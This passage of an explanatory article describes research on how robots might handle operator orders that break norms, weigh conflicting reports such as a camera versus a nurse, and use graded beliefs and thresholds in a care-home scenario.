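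Briggs suggests that the robot talk to the operator before treating him as malicious, to find out whether he knows the norm, whether he realises that his order would break it, and whether he still wants the robot to proceed. When the operator tells it to go straight, the robot could reply that this would knock down the red tower, which gives an honest operator the chance to correct himself. Briggs acknowledges that a dishonest operator can lie in this conversation too.

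### Conflicting reports and degrees of belief

The Rensselaer researchers have since worked on what a robot should do when its information is contradictory or uncertain. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) consider an agent that must solve an ethical problem using reports from many other agents, some of which are only repeating what others told them. They expect these reports to contradict each other, so the agent must compare the arguments for and against each claim instead of adding every report to its premises. They develop the method around one worked scenario.

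Suppose a camera in the care home reports that a resident on the floor is injured, while a nurse reports that the resident is doing stretching exercises. If the robot entered both reports in DCEC as beliefs, they would contradict each other and the robot could derive any statement from them. If it instead compares the two reports and finds the nurse's stronger, it can believe that the resident is unhurt and revise that belief if the resident calls for help.

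This comparison requires beliefs that come in degrees. Bello and colleagues mentioned a scale of nine belief strengths in 2015, and *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* (2024) applies graded beliefs to robots that cannot perceive everything clearly. The first of its three case studies is the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether a game-show contestant should switch doors, which tests reasoning under uncertainty but involves no sensors. The other two are closer to Briggs's objection, but both rely on simulation. One involves PERI.2, and the other uses ARCADIA, a computer model of human perception and attention. In 2025, Slowik still listed obstructed vision among PERI.2's unmet challenges.

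Both methods help once a robot has reports as sentences. For example, they could let Briggs's robot weigh "the tower is green" against the report from its camera. But another component must still turn the camera image into a sentence such as "the resident is injured", and a grade attached to that sentence is only as reliable as that component's estimate of its own reliability. The robot also needs a reason to give one source more weight than another, and a malicious operator with a good record could still mislead it.

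The manager's instruction to help anyone the robot believes to be injured also doesn't specify how strong the belhas to be. A weak belief should be enough for the robot to ask whether the resident is all right, because asking does little harm. Lifting her off the floor could hurt her if she has a broken hip, so the robot should perhaps do that only when it is nearly certain that she is unhurt. The manager would have to add a threshold for each of these duties to the norm base, since the prover cannot derive one from the word "believes".
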